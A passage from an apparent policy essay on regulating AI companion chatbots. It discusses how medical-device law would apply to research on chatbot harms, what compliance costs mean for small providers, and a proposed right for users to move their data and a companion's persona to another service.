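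A public provider without advertising would lose nothing from the first of these and could meet a reasonable duty of care. It might have more trouble with medical-device law. Goutbeek warns that studying a chatbot's harms in a clinical setting would make the chatbot count as a medical device, which would then need all the relevant approvals. A public operator that wanted to measure its companion's effect on depression could therefore face more paperwork than a company that did no such research. The new law could allow this research under an ethics committee's supervision.

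Almost any compliance work will cost small providers more per user. If legal advice, records and reports cost $100,000 a year, that is $1 per user for a service with 100,000 users and $33 for one with 3,000. Proving safety before launch, as Bernstein wants, would cost far more because it requires a trial with hundreds of people. Exempting small operators would be a mistake, because a badly run companion can harm even a few users, and a company could divide its product among several small firms to escape the rules. Regulators could instead publish standard procedures and let providers that use the same companion share one trial and one audit.

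A right to take a companion to another service might help a public competitor more than any other change. Under EU data protection law, people can already ask a company for the data they have provided in a form that another service can read. That should cover what they typed, but it generally leaves out what the company has inferred about them, and it may leave out the persona. A law could add both. Someone who disliked a new owner or a sudden change could then move to a public service without starting again, although the companion might still sound different on another model. Companies would object that rivals could copy their characters, so the new right should cover only a user's own copy. A public operator would also have to let people leave for Character.AI just as easily.
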